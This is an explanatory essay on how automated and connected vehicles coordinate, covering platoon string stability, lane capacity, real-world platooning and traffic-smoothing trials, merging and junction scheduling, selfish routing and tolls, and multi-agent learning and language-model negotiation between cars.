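A platoon also has to keep small disturbances from growing. Suppose Car 2's speed swings by 1 m/s above and below its average. Car 3's speed will swing in response, by a larger or smaller amount, and Car 4's will swing in response to Car 3's. The gain is the size of one car's swing divided by that of the car ahead. A platoon is string stable if the gain is at most 1 at every frequency, so that no disturbance grows as it passes back along the line.

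For the control law above, the square of the gain at frequency ω is

[(*k*<sub>g</sub> − *k*<sub>a</sub>ω²)² + *k*<sub>v</sub>²ω²] / [(*k*<sub>g</sub> − ω²)² + (*k*<sub>v</sub> + *k*<sub>g</sub>*h*)²ω²].

If *k*<sub>a</sub> is between 0 and 1, this is at most 1 at every frequency exactly when

*k*<sub>g</sub>*h*² + 2*k*<sub>v</sub>*h* ≥ 2(1 − *k*<sub>a</sub>).

Without radio, *k*<sub>a</sub> is 0 and the right-hand side is 2. A car that tries to keep a fixed distance regardless of speed has *h* = 0, so it can never meet the condition. A car that keeps a fixed time gap can meet it if the gap is long enough. Radio shrinks the right-hand side, so the platoon can use a shorter gap.

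The table uses illustrative settings of *k*<sub>g</sub> = 0.2 and *k*<sub>v</sub> = 0.7, with time measured in seconds. The last two columns assume a time gap of 0.6 seconds and one swing every 23 seconds, the worst case for radar alone.

| | Shortest stable time gap | Gain per car | Swing of 1 m/s after ten followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar only (*k*<sub>a</sub> = 0) | 1.22 s | 1.08 | 2.1 m/s |
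| Radar and radio (*k*<sub>a</sub> = 0.8) | 0.28 s | 0.92 | 0.45 m/s |

A gain of 1.08 would be hard to notice in a single car, but over ten cars it doubles the disturbance. The drivers at the back may have to brake hard for something the lead driver barely felt.

The calculation assumes that each car produces its commanded acceleration immediately, whereas real engines and brakes lag. With these settings and a gap of 0.6 seconds, the platoon stays string stable even when radio messages arrive up to about 0.3 seconds late. Losing the radio is worse, because each follower then needs a gap of 1.22 seconds instead of 0.6. At 30 m/s that is nearly 19 more metres per car, so the tenth follower has to drop back by about 186 metres.

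Some designs send each car information from several vehicles ahead. *A new platooning model for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2024) notes that most existing models work this way, which adds complexity and radio traffic, especially when human drivers are mixed in. Platoon control can also run outside the cars. In *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026), researchers ran a platoon of three physical and five virtual vehicles around a 245-metre track, with the automated vehicles' control algorithms running in the cloud.

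String stability also matters for cars already on sale. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compares 24 vehicles following a leader under commercial adaptive cruise control with 24 under human control, to measure how much more fuel the automated followers use and how much more carbon dioxide they emit. Automating each car separately can therefore make the group's movement worse.

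### How many cars fit in a lane

Shorter gaps are attractive because they let a lane carry more vehicles. If every car has length *L*, speed *v* and time gap *h*, the number that pass a point each second is

*v* / (*L* + *vh*).

Shortening the time gap between cars from 1.5 seconds to 0.6 seconds more than doubles the number of cars a lane can carry at the same speed. At 30 m/s with 5-metre cars, a 1.5-second gap means each car takes up 50 metres of road, so 30/50 = 0.6 cars pass per second, or 2,160 an hour. With a 0.6-second gap, each car takes up 23 metres, so 30/23 cars pass per second, or about 4,700 an hour.

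The sum describes one endless, perfectly regular line. More realistic assumptions lower the result:

| Traffic in the lane at 30 m/s | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|
| Every car at 0.6 s | 4,700 |
| Every car at 0.6 s plus a 2-metre standstill gap | 4,320 |
| Platoons of ten at 0.6 s, with 1.5 s between platoons | 4,200 |
| Half of all cars equipped, in random order | 2,500 |
| One car in five equipped, in random order | 2,210 |

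The last two rows fall so far because a car can use the short gap only if the car ahead sends its acceleration. If a fraction *p* of cars have the equipment and the order is random, only *p*² of all cars are equipped and follow an equipped car. With one car in five equipped, that is 4% of traffic. Connected cars with human drivers would help, since they could send their acceleration too. *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning* (2025) simulates different mixtures of connected, automated and ordinary vehicles, with 100 vehicles in random order for 20 minutes.

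The sum also leaves out lane changes, exits, weather and unequal brakes. At 30 m/s, a gap of 0.6 seconds is 18 metres. Suppose Car 2 brakes at 8 m/s² in an emergency and stops in 56.25 metres. If Car 3 can manage only 6 m/s², it needs 75 metres and hits Car 2 even if it starts braking at the same instant. With the 0.19-second delay from the earlier time budget, it would need a gap of about 24.5 metres. A platoon therefore needs data on how well each member can brake, and the car with the weakest brakes may have to go in front.

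Early plans for automated motorways tried to limit this danger. They grouped 8 to 25 cars into each platoon, with about a metre between cars and a full braking distance between platoons, so that a crash would involve at most one platoon.

### Platoons on public roads

Early trials showed that the control works. In 1997, a US consortium demonstrated high-speed platooning on Interstate 15 in San Diego, using communication between vehicles. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the consortium struggled with reliable communication, accurate positioning and the cost of scaling up infrastructure, and that the programme ended when federal research budgets tightened.

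In January 2012, the European project SARTRE tested a lead truck and three automated cars near Barcelona at up to 90 km/h, with gaps of at most 6 metres. At 90 km/h, a car covers 6 metres in 0.24 seconds. A professional driver drove the truck, and the design let any car leave the line at any time. In 2016, trucks of six brands drove to the Netherlands from several European cities in a platooning challenge organised by the Dutch government.

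Later trials in Asia tested platoons in harder conditions. Trucks from different manufacturers first drove as a platoon on Japan's Shin-Tomei Expressway in January 2018. In November 2019, Hyundai demonstrated a motorway platoon in Korea whose trucks coped with other vehicles cutting in and out and all braked at once in an emergency. In February 2021, Japanese ministries ran a platoon on part of the Shin-Tomei with nobody in the driver's seat of the following trucks, although staff sat in the passenger seats for safety.

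Peloton Technology, founded in California in 2011, tried to turn the idea into a product. Its system linked two trucks by direct radio so that the rear truck automatically copied the front truck's acceleration and braking, while each driver steered their own truck. Before two trucks could link up, an operations centre had to approve the pair, their order, the road and the weather.

Trucks driving close together used less fuel in tests. In a 2013 test on Interstate 80 in Utah, at about 103 km/h with a gap of 11 metres, the rear truck used 10% less fuel and the front truck 4.5% less. In 2014, a US national laboratory measured a combined saving of 6.4% at 89 km/h with a gap of 9 metres. The combined saving was still above 5% at 23 metres. But Peloton first promised a commercial system for 2017, then for the end of 2018, and closed in summer 2021.

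Several things probably made the product hard to sell. Both trucks still needed a paid driver, so customers saved only fuel, and only when two equipped trucks were on the same approved road at the same time. If a pair could link up for a third of its mileage, a 6.4% saving would shrink to about 2%. Most US states also still banned truck platooning in mid-2018.

Driverless trucking has since become commercial, with each truck making its own trip. In October 2026, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026) reported that autonomous Volvo trucks were hauling freight for a customer directly to other companies' facilities. Another developer, Kodiak, was running trucks between Dallas and Houston without its safety observers having to take control, and planned to remove the observers by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak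 Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). A convoy behind a human-driven lead truck is most appealing when the following trucks cannot drive themselves. Once they can, its main benefit is saving fuel, and Peloton's experience suggests that this alone may not be enough to justify a convoy.

### Is a platoon one agent?

Vehicles in a platoon share a single goal, to keep short gaps and a steady speed along the lane for one stretch of road. That goal doesn't cover their destinations, so each vehicle leaves when it reaches its exit.

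Even within those limits, the platoon does poorly on the test of having one representation. Car 4 tracks its own gap and speed and stores the latest message from Car 3. It learns about Car 2 only through what Car 3 does. Hu and colleagues call this general pattern "information exchange", in which each vehicle keeps its own model of the world and uses messages to correct or supplement it.

It is harder to judge whether a platoon passes the test of one goal. Each follower's control law corrects only that car's own gap and speed, yet the platoon as a whole moves smoothly when the laws' constants are right. In this it resembles the actor-critic system of Jørgensen and colleagues, which had a goal that neither part had alone. But a follower with fixed constants never changes its strategy, whatever rules the other cars adopt, so a plain platoon is at most a trivial agent under Jørgensen and colleagues'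 conditions.

A platoon that could choose its order, its gaps and its members would do better. If Car 3 had weak brakes, the platoon could move it to the front or refuse to admit it. Peloton's operations centre made such choices from outside the trucks, so the pair of trucks passes the test of control from within only if the centre counts as part of the pair.

A platoon handles some disruptions better than others. If Car 4 leaves, Cars 2 and 3 carry on as before. If a human driver cuts in between Cars 3 and 4, Car 4 loses the acceleration signal from the car directly ahead, has to widen its gap and may end up leading a new platoon of one. The cars in front still share the goal, but the two parts of the original platoon don't have to rejoin.

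### Smoothing traffic with scattered cars

Cars can also influence traffic as a group without driving next to each other. Stop-and-go waves, or phantom jams, form on busy roads when ordinary human driving amplifies small disturbances, an effect called string instability. A car that leaves extra space and avoids braking hard can absorb part of a wave.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports an early test of this idea. Researchers put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around. In one run, a stop-and-go wave was visible after 93 seconds, although nothing blocked the track. They then controlled the speed of one car, either automatically or through a trained driver, which damped the wave.

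That car smoothed the movement of about twenty others without exchanging messages with them or sharing a goal. A bystander who saw traffic on the ring become orderly might well think the drivers had begun to cooperate. Vehicles moving smoothly together is therefore weak evidence that they share a goal.

The CIRCLES project, a consortium of US universities working with carmakers and the state of Tennessee, tested the idea with 100 cars in morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022. The consortium's announcement, *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* (Vanderbilt University), lists 100 Nissan Rogues, while Lee and colleagues describe a fleet of three models from different makers, including 97 Rogues.

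The control system had two layers:

1. Each car reported its speed and position once a second over the mobile network. A commercial service supplied average speeds for stretches of about half a mile, roughly three minutes late.
2. A central program called the Speed Planner combined the two sources, corrected for the delay, and computed a target speed for each part of the road.
3. Each car downloaded its target. In 97 of the cars, a neural network trained by trial and error then chose a speed and one of three following gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds.
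4. A small computer entered these choices by electronically "pressing" the buttons of the car's own cruise control, which kept its normal safety functions.

Without the correction for delay in step 2, the Speed Planner would send cars instructions for a wave that had already moved on. Waves typically travel backwards at very roughly 15 to 20 km/h, so in three minutes a wave moves between 0.75 and 1 kilometre.

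Training penalized the neural network for straying from the planner's target speed, but also for accelerating sharply, using fuel, and following too closely or too far back. A car could therefore depart from the target speed.

The team hired more than 150 drivers, assigned them routes and lanes, and asked them to keep the system on in those lanes. On one four-mile section, 276 cameras recorded every vehicle, including those outside the experiment.

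IEEE Control Systems published the main results in February 2025, along with companion articles including *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*. The controllers were active 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November, when drivers were more comfortable with the automation and the cars received traffic information more reliably. Lee and colleagues did not expect so few cars to remove every traffic wave, and some waves remained.

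The team did find episodes suggesting that the controllers helped. Early on 16 November, two active cars damped a wave, which grew again as four inactive cars passed through it and shrank when more active ones arrived. Later that morning, an area of high fuel use coincided with a cluster of inactive cars, and no area as large appeared the next day. Lee and colleagues conclude only that the cars may have helped overall, and give no total for the fuel saved. Traffic varies from day to day, so comparing two days cannot isolate the controllers' effect.

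*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) provides the best evidence for the effect of a single car. It covers one vehicle that used a different, model-based controller in the same experiment. Controlled cars made up about 1% to 3% of traffic, so each had 30 to 100 human drivers around it. By measuring how much speeds varied, the researchers found that this one car could dissipate a traffic wave in open traffic.

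On the agency tests, the Nashville fleet does better than a platoon in several ways, although its cars did not coordinate directly with their neighbours:

- **One representation.** The Speed Planner maintained a single picture of traffic along the road, and every controlled car received targets derived from it. The picture was coarse, and each car added its own local data.
- **One goal.** The planner optimised the flow of all traffic, including cars outside the group. Its designers could also replace that objective with another.
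- **Action guided by both.** A new target changed what the cars did, but only when the drivers had the system on.
- **Robustness.** The planner kept working while cars came and went for drivers' breaks, and cars of different makes could fill the same role.
- **Control from within.** The planner belonged to the system, but each driver could switch the controller off.

The planner and its cars can reasonably be called one agent with a narrow purpose, at least while most of the controllers were active. But the single-car result suggests that acting as one agent may have added little, since one car could damp a wave through its own controller. The experiment also avoided the usual conflict over destinations. The project paid the drivers to drive set loops, so they had no trips of their own for traffic smoothing to delay.

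### Merging by negotiation or by instruction

Platoons make merging harder. Ten 5-metre cars with 18-metre gaps form a line 212 metres long. Car 1 may reach the end of the ramp beside the middle of that line, so somebody has to decide where the line opens to let it in.

Negotiation between the cars needs no roadside equipment, and each car can account for drawbacks that only it has data on. But Car 1 evaluates only the gaps it requests, and the cars that receive its requests may reject them.

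If a roadside unit prescribes the order, it works through all the cars together:

1. Each car reports its position and speed when it enters a control zone before the merge.
2. The unit predicts when each would reach the merging point if nobody adjusted.
3. It chooses an order and gives each car a time to arrive, far enough apart to be safe.
4. Each car adjusts its speed to arrive on time, and the unit revises the schedule if one cannot.

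The unit can consider far more merging orders than a pair of cars can. Cars in the same lane keep their order, so three on the motorway and one on the ramp can merge in four ways, while ten on the motorway and five on the ramp can merge in 3,003.

Sometimes the order in which cars merge makes no difference to their total delay. Suppose Car 2 passes the merging point at 8 seconds, Cars 1 and 3 would both arrive at 9, and cars must pass 1.5 seconds apart. One of the two passes at 9.5 seconds, half a second late, and the other at 11, two seconds late, so the total delay is 2.5 seconds whichever goes first. Cars 1 and 3 still have something to bargain over, but both orders are equally good for a group that only minimises total delay.

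Letting vehicles go in order of arrival can waste energy when their masses differ. A 40-tonne lorry that slows from 25 to 20 m/s loses 4.5 megajoules of kinetic energy, while a 1.5-tonne car loses 0.17 megajoules. To save energy, the group should usually let the lorry keep its speed, even if the car arrived first.

Under a common rule called first in, first out, cars merge in the order in which they entered the zone. *Energy-efficient Merging of Connected and Automated Vehicles using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) compares this rule in simulation with a method that takes energy into account and uses mathematical limits on the controls to keep vehicles safely apart. With vehicles of equal mass, the method cut average energy use by 13.8%, from 217 to 187 watt-hours per kilometre, and average travel time by 3.9%. It cut energy use slightly more when the vehicles had different masses.

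*A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes a real Audi A3 that followed optimised speeds around Mcity, a test track in Michigan. Its fuel economy on the ramp was 20.6% better than with a human driver. Over the whole route, which also included a reduced-speed zone and a roundabout, fuel economy improved by 20% and travel time fell by 17% from 218 seconds. Most of the gain came from avoiding stops and starts. A closed track excludes drivers who would ignore the plan, so these figures are probably close to the best case.

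Whether vehicles negotiate or follow instructions matters less for group agency than what the method optimises. First in, first out gives the group no common goal, even if a roadside unit enforces it, because it only orders vehicles by arrival time. Minimising the total energy that all vehicles use does give them a common goal, and it can require a car that arrived first to give way. But that goal lasts only until the merge is complete.

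### Booking a path through a junction

A junction is harder than a merge because paths cross from several directions. In 2004, the computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed replacing traffic lights with reservations. A computer at the junction divides the surface into small tiles and keeps a record of which car has booked which tile at which moment:

1. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time, speed, size and intended turn.
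2. The computer simulates the car's path and lists the tiles it would occupy at each moment.
3. If all of them are free, the computer books them and confirms. If another car already has one of them at that moment, it refuses.
4. A car without a reservation slows down and asks again. It must not enter until it has one.
5. A car with a reservation has to arrive at the promised time and speed, or cancel.

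The method saves time because a car needs each tile only briefly. A 5-metre car at 15 m/s clears a 3-metre tile in about 0.53 seconds. With a margin of 0.2 seconds before and after, crossing traffic can use the tile again in under a second. A traffic light keeps whole lanes waiting even when the space in front of them is empty.

The tight timing depends on nearly everyone taking part. Pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers without radios cannot book tiles. The computer has no information about whether such a driver will turn, so to be safe it would have to keep clear every tile the car might use, for as long as the car might need. If 95% of cars can make reservations, the chance that all of the next 20 can is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99%, it is still only 82%.

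Dresner and Stone later combined reservations with lights, so that human drivers could cross on green while automated cars could also book a path on red. *Optimization-based Coordination of Traffic Lights and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (2025) also keeps the lights and coordinates them with automated vehicles' movements. It measures the average time vehicles take to cross the control zone and the total fuel they use. Human drivers can follow lights, but keeping them gives up some of the time that tile-by-tile booking would save.

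Simple reservations do not produce a group goal. The junction does well on the test of one representation, because its computer keeps a single record of who will be where. But the computer grants requests in the order they arrive and refuses any that conflict with earlier ones. If Car 1 requests its tiles just before an approaching line of ten cars does, it may get them even though all ten then have to slow down. A computer that scheduled every crossing to minimise total delay could make Car 1 wait, and would then have a goal that settles such conflicts. It would also depend more on full participation, since a single unconnected car could disrupt the schedule for everyone.

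## Where does a common goal come from, and who bears its cost?

A junction computer that minimises total delay may make Car 1 wait so that ten other cars can pass, and somebody has to choose that goal. Designers can write it into every car's software, as in the version of the ramp example where all five cars minimise their total delay. Cars with separate goals can also bargain until they accept a common plan, or a road authority can set tolls and rules so that cars pursuing only their own goals produce a good result for traffic as a whole.

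All of these can lead to the same traffic, but they treat passengers differently when the group's interest conflicts with theirs.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example of this conflict in 1920. Two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road always takes one hour. On the narrow road, the travel time in hours equals the fraction *x* of travellers who use it, so the trip takes half an hour if half of them use it and a full hour if all of them do.

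Suppose each traveller wants only to minimize their own travel time. As long as anyone is still on the wide road, the narrow one takes less than an hour, so people keep switching to it. Everyone ends up on the narrow road, and the average trip takes 1 hour.

The system optimum is the pattern of traffic that minimises total travel cost. Here the average travel time is

*C*(*x*) = (1 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × *x* = 1 − *x* + *x*².

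The average travel time is lowest at *x* = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour. Selfish travellers miss this optimum because they ignore the delay they cause others. Someone who joins the narrow road spends *x* hours there and slows down everyone else on it, which adds another *x* hours to their combined travel time. Sending another traveller down the narrow road therefore lowers the average only while 2*x* is less than 1, but a selfish traveller takes it while *x* is less than 1.

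Economists call the ratio of the selfish result to the optimum, here 4/3, the price of anarchy. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that 4/3 is the highest possible ratio when travel times rise linearly with traffic, but the ratio has no upper limit when travel times rise sharply as a road approaches its capacity. Losses in real cities may be smaller. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an upper estimate of 1.11 to 1.22 for Singapore, and proves that in a broad class of networks the ratio approaches 1 when traffic is very light or very heavy.

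The optimum saves 15 minutes on average, but only half the travellers benefit. They spend 30 minutes on the narrow road, while the other half spend an hour on the wide road, as long as they would have spent if everyone had been selfish. Anyone on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching. *The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014) therefore calls the optimum unstable "in a social sense".

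### Whose agent is the car?

Suppose Car 3 takes its passenger home by the wide road because the group's goal requires it, and the trip takes half an hour longer than it could have. The passenger might reasonably ask whom the car is working for. Stopping at a red light also delays the passenger, but the law imposes that delay on everyone, whereas here the car's own software delays this passenger to benefit strangers.

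**Tolls** avoid the problem by letting each car serve only its passenger. The authority charges users of the narrow road for the delay they cause others, which at the optimum is worth half an hour. Selfish cars then divide evenly between the two roads, because travel time plus any toll is equivalent to one hour on either. But travellers already spent an hour before the toll, so they are no better off, and the whole saving goes to whoever collects the money.

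**Compensation** returns the toll revenue, which is equivalent to 15 minutes per traveller. If the authority pays that amount to everyone, a trip on the narrow road is equivalent to 30 + 30 − 15 = 45 minutes, and a trip on the wide road to 60 − 15 = 45 minutes. Everyone is better off than under selfish routing. The calculation assumes that all travellers value their time equally. If they don't, the narrow road goes to those who will pay most for it, who may include Car 1's passenger, who has a flight to catch, or a rich person who is in no hurry.

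Turn-taking needs no money. If each car takes the wide road every other day, each passenger's trip averages 45 minutes. But somebody has to keep track of the turns, because a car can save its passenger half an hour by skipping a slow day. A fixed schedule also can't adjust for urgency, so Car 1's slow day might fall on the day of the flight.

Rules can have the same effect as tolls. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows that making roads slower or more costly can reduce the total loss. For two parallel roads with linear travel times, this method lowers the worst ratio from 4/3 to about 1.19, and in Pigou's example it removes the loss. For instance, a gate on the narrow road could impose long waits whenever more than half the travellers try to use it. The prospect of waiting would keep the rest on the wide road, without compensation.

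Under a toll or a gate, the traffic as a whole moves as if its goal were to reduce total travel time, though no individual car has that goal. This is much like the actor-critic system of Jørgensen and colleagues. But when demand changes, someone has to set a new toll. If the road authority sets it from outside, the traffic fails the test of control from within.

Turn-taking may be the best reason for a passenger to choose a car that sometimes takes the slow road. If other people's cars do the same, a passenger with an even chance of getting either road has an expected trip of 45 minutes instead of an hour. The car then serves its passenger by serving the group. This reason doesn't apply to a passenger who gets the slow road every day.

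### One reward for the whole team

If designers write the same goal into every car, the cars still have to work out how to achieve it. Researchers usually describe this task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of agents, each with its own possible actions;
- a set of states of the world, with the probability that each combination of actions leads from one state to another;
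- for each agent, observations that reveal only part of the state;
- a single reward that depends on the state and everyone's actions, and is the same for all agents.

Each agent must choose its actions based on its own history of observations. The team's problem is to find the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward. At the ramp, the state includes every car's position and speed, each car observes what its sensors and radio receive, and the reward is minus the sum of the five delays.

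The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps and cars. Suppose each car has five possible actions and observes at each step only whether there is a gap. A five-step plan needs an action for every possible history of observations, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 of these. One car therefore has 5³¹ possible plans, or about 5 × 10²¹, and five cars together have about 10¹⁰⁸. Car 3 can't simplify its task by tracking the likely state of the road, as a lone planner could, because its best action depends on what Car 1 will do, which depends on observations that Car 3 doesn't have. In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that even with two agents, no method can solve every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

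If all five cars could share every observation instantly and without loss, they would face the same problem as a single decision-maker controlling five cars, which is still hard but much easier. In this precise sense, communication could turn several agents into one, assuming they already have the same reward.

Since exact solutions are out of reach, engineers often use central training with local execution:

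1. They simulate many merges, in which a training program has access to every car's position and actions.
2. Part of the program, the critic, estimates how well the whole group is doing.
3. Each car has its own policy, the actor, which receives only what that car could observe on the road. Training makes an action more likely if the critic rates the result above what it expected.
4. After training, engineers discard the critic and install the actors in the cars.

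Cars that were trained together can coordinate their actions even when each one acts separately, but they will coordinate less well if a car from another maker, trained elsewhere, joins them.

Without something like the critic, a shared reward can work badly. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in a small Hungarian town and replaced 377 of them with automated cars. Each automated car learned its route separately by trial and error. When the automated cars tried to minimise everyone's average travel time, their own trips became 23% longer, human drivers' trips became 0.27% shorter, and the average for all traffic rose by 7%. When each automated car tried to minimise only its own travel time, the average for all traffic fell by about 1%.

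The cars that had the common goal were worse at achieving it than the cars that didn't, probably because one car's choice of route barely affects an average over many drivers, so the reward gives the car little information about whether it chose well. List's account of agency treats having a goal and being able to pursue it as separate conditions, and these cars met only the first.

### Putting a weight on other people's time

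A car can also give the group's interest only some weight. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic*, gave car *i* the reward

*R*<sub>i</sub> = cos(φ) × (own performance) + sin(φ) × (sum of the other vehicles' performance).

The angle φ comes from social psychology, where it measures how much a person cares about others' outcomes. At 0° the car considers only itself, at 45° it gives every vehicle equal weight, and at 90° it considers only the others.

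In the earlier ramp example, giving way delays Car 3 by two seconds and saves the other cars five seconds in total. Car 3 gives way if 5 sin(φ) is greater than 2 cos(φ), which is true for any angle above about 22°. Even a fairly selfish car would therefore make room.

Sharing a goal requires more than giving way. At 45°, all five cars maximise the same sum if they all consider the same vehicles. At 30°, Car 3 still gives way, but each car favours its own passenger, so the five cars have different goals that often lead to the same action. The goals differ even at 90°, because each car leaves itself out of the sum, and two such cars could each wait for the other to go first. Altruism therefore doesn't automatically give a group one goal. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis of traffic at a bottleneck, uses the same angle to combine a car's own delay with the burden it imposes on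 others, and allows the angle to vary between vehicles.

Toghi and colleagues tested angles of 0° (selfish) and 45° (altruistic) in a simulated motorway merge, where a car with a simulated human driver tried to join automated cars already on the motorway. When the automated cars were selfish, the merging car usually crashed after about 220 metres or got stuck on the ramp. When they were altruistic, it merged safely and travelled about 450 metres. There were also fewer crashes overall, and vehicles travelled further on average.

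In one simulation run, an automated car that couldn't change lanes slowed down and held back the traffic behind it to open a gap. The drivers behind also lost time, though they hadn't chosen to be altruistic. The simulated human drivers followed a simple model, so the experiment doesn't show how real drivers would respond to being held up.

In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to choosing routes. They score each car on its travel time plus a weight β times the delay it causes everyone else. They measure that delay by rerunning the simulated day without the car. Unlike a shared average, this figure measures the effect of each car's own presence.

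The simulation included 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt, 40% of them automated. The table shows how travel times changed compared with when all the drivers were human.

| What the automated cars minimise | Human drivers | Automated cars | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| Own time plus delay to others, β = 0.1 | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% |
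| The same, but only for the 10% of cars with most influence on traffic | +1.50% | −3.78% | −0.61% |

With the small weight, human drivers lost less time and traffic as a whole improved. The automated cars gained another 0.05 points, but this is much smaller than the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the weight did not harm them on average. Raising β to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 points, while the automated cars lost 1.3 points and traffic as a whole did slightly worse than with selfish cars. By Pigou's calculation, the weight should be 1, equivalent to the full toll. The learned policies got worse at weights far below that, perhaps because small, noisy effects on a thousand other vehicles are hard to learn from.

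The averages also don't show whose trips became longer. In the last row, the trips of the 10% of cars that considered others became 0.18% longer than before automation, while the other automated cars' trips became 4.21% shorter. Psarou and colleagues chose the 10% by how much their routes affected traffic, and every car made the same trip at the same time each day. About 41 passengers would therefore have longer trips every day because of where they live and when they travel. Taking turns would be difficult because other cars' routes affect traffic less, so compensating these passengers looks more suitable. Without compensation, a carmaker could attract customers by leaving out the weight given to other cars. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) also leaves open how to keep rewards that include this weight fair and attractive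 to passengers.

### Negotiating in words

Cars can bargain without having the same goal in advance. Language models let them do this in ordinary sentences instead of fixed message formats. In *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), cars whose planned paths conflict take turns sending messages of up to 18 words. They negotiate only about speed, so each message states whether the sender will stop, slow down, keep its speed or speed up, and what it requests of the others. After each round, an evaluator scores the plan for safety, efficiency and agreement, and the cars use its criticism in the next round. Meanwhile, a faster planner keeps driving each car.

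Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *CoLMIN* that cars often stuck to their first proposals. In their system, the models propose several plans in each round, and an evaluator scores them, with safety counting for half the score. Negotiation ends when a plan scores at least 0.85 out of 1. If none does within three rounds, the best plan so far wins.

Both teams used a simulated benchmark of junctions, merges and lane changes, with two to eight negotiating cars. A run succeeds only if the cars complete their routes without any penalty.

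| Test | Fixed traffic rules | CoLMDriver | CoLMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 72% | 80% | 81% |
| All scenarios, with other traffic | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Merges only | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| Lane changes only | 25% | 50% | 63% |

Negotiation helped most with lane changes, where several cars had to cross each other's paths. In merges, a fixed rule about who yields did nearly as well. Negotiating with too many cars was harmful. When Liu and colleagues removed the step that selects cars with conflicting paths for negotiation, the cars kept stopping and no run succeeded.

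More frequent agreement didn't lead to much better driving. CoLMIN's cars reached a valid agreement in 86% of negotiations, compared with 34% for a baseline method. But CoLMIN's overall success rate was only one percentage point higher than CoLMDriver's, a difference of less than one route in a 46-route benchmark.

Negotiation in CoLMIN took 9.5 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 30 m/s to travel 285 metres. The whole merge in the earlier time budget took only 3.44 seconds. When the simulation included the models' delays, the driving score in merges fell by about 7% for CoLMDriver and 3% for CoLMIN. These small drops are encouraging, but Huang and colleagues point out that the simulation cannot fully reflect sensor noise, positioning errors, radio delays or the variety of human drivers.

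These systems also test bargaining less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues instruct every car to ensure the safety and efficiency of all the vehicles involved, and the evaluator scores plans by similar standards. The designers have therefore supplied most of the common goal, and the cars mainly negotiate how to achieve it. A real test of bargaining would give each car a passenger whose interests conflict with those of the other passengers.

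Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, ran such a test with office tasks instead of driving. Each language-model agent served a different user, and the users shared a limited resource. When 4 to 16 users shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64%. In another task, four agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline. Teams achieved 81% and the single agent 92%, but teams with a leader and a published order of priority reached 97%. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader.

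Cars differ from office software, but the result is consistent with the merging figures. When agents represent different people, a clear rule about who goes first may help more than better communication between them.

### Does good collective behaviour require central control?

Varga (2017), in *Game Theory Models for the Verification of the Collective Behaviour*, argues that designers may have no alternative to central control. The argument has four steps:

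1. Classical results limit the harm of selfish routing, for example to a ratio of 4/3. But they assume that traffic settles into an equilibrium, which drivers reach by repeating the same situation and learning from it.
2. Automated cars will instead choose routes one by one, using live traffic data. In a model of this behaviour, traffic may keep fluctuating and never reach an equilibrium. Cars may even do worse with live data than without it.
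3. Cars could report their intended routes to a central service that forecasts traffic. This helps, but there is still no general guarantee, because the forecast misses the choices that other cars are making at the same moment.
4. If nobody can verify that independent cars will behave well together, central control is the only viable way to ensure near-optimal traffic.

Varga proposes avoiding the last step by having cars that share their intentions decide at different times, which might let traffic settle down. The proof covers only a small network with a single stream of traffic, and Varga offers the general claim as a conjecture.

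Later evidence supports the worry about live data. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running the same GPT model chose between two identical roads every day. An even split would give everyone a 60-minute trip. With no traffic report, almost all the agents switched roads every day, and the average trip took 96 minutes. When a message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average fell to 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many others would probably switch to that road, about 96% of the agents crowded onto the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but the pattern lasted for 100 rounds.

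The agents' similarity caused this more than selfishness did. Groups of people who received the same message and warning stayed close to an even split. With 20 agents, the average was 65 minutes when only five received the warning and 95 minutes when all 20 did. Other model families shifted in the same direction but didn't converge on one road.

When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. In Psarou and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, selfish automated cars saved time while human drivers lost it, so automation doesn't always benefit the same group.

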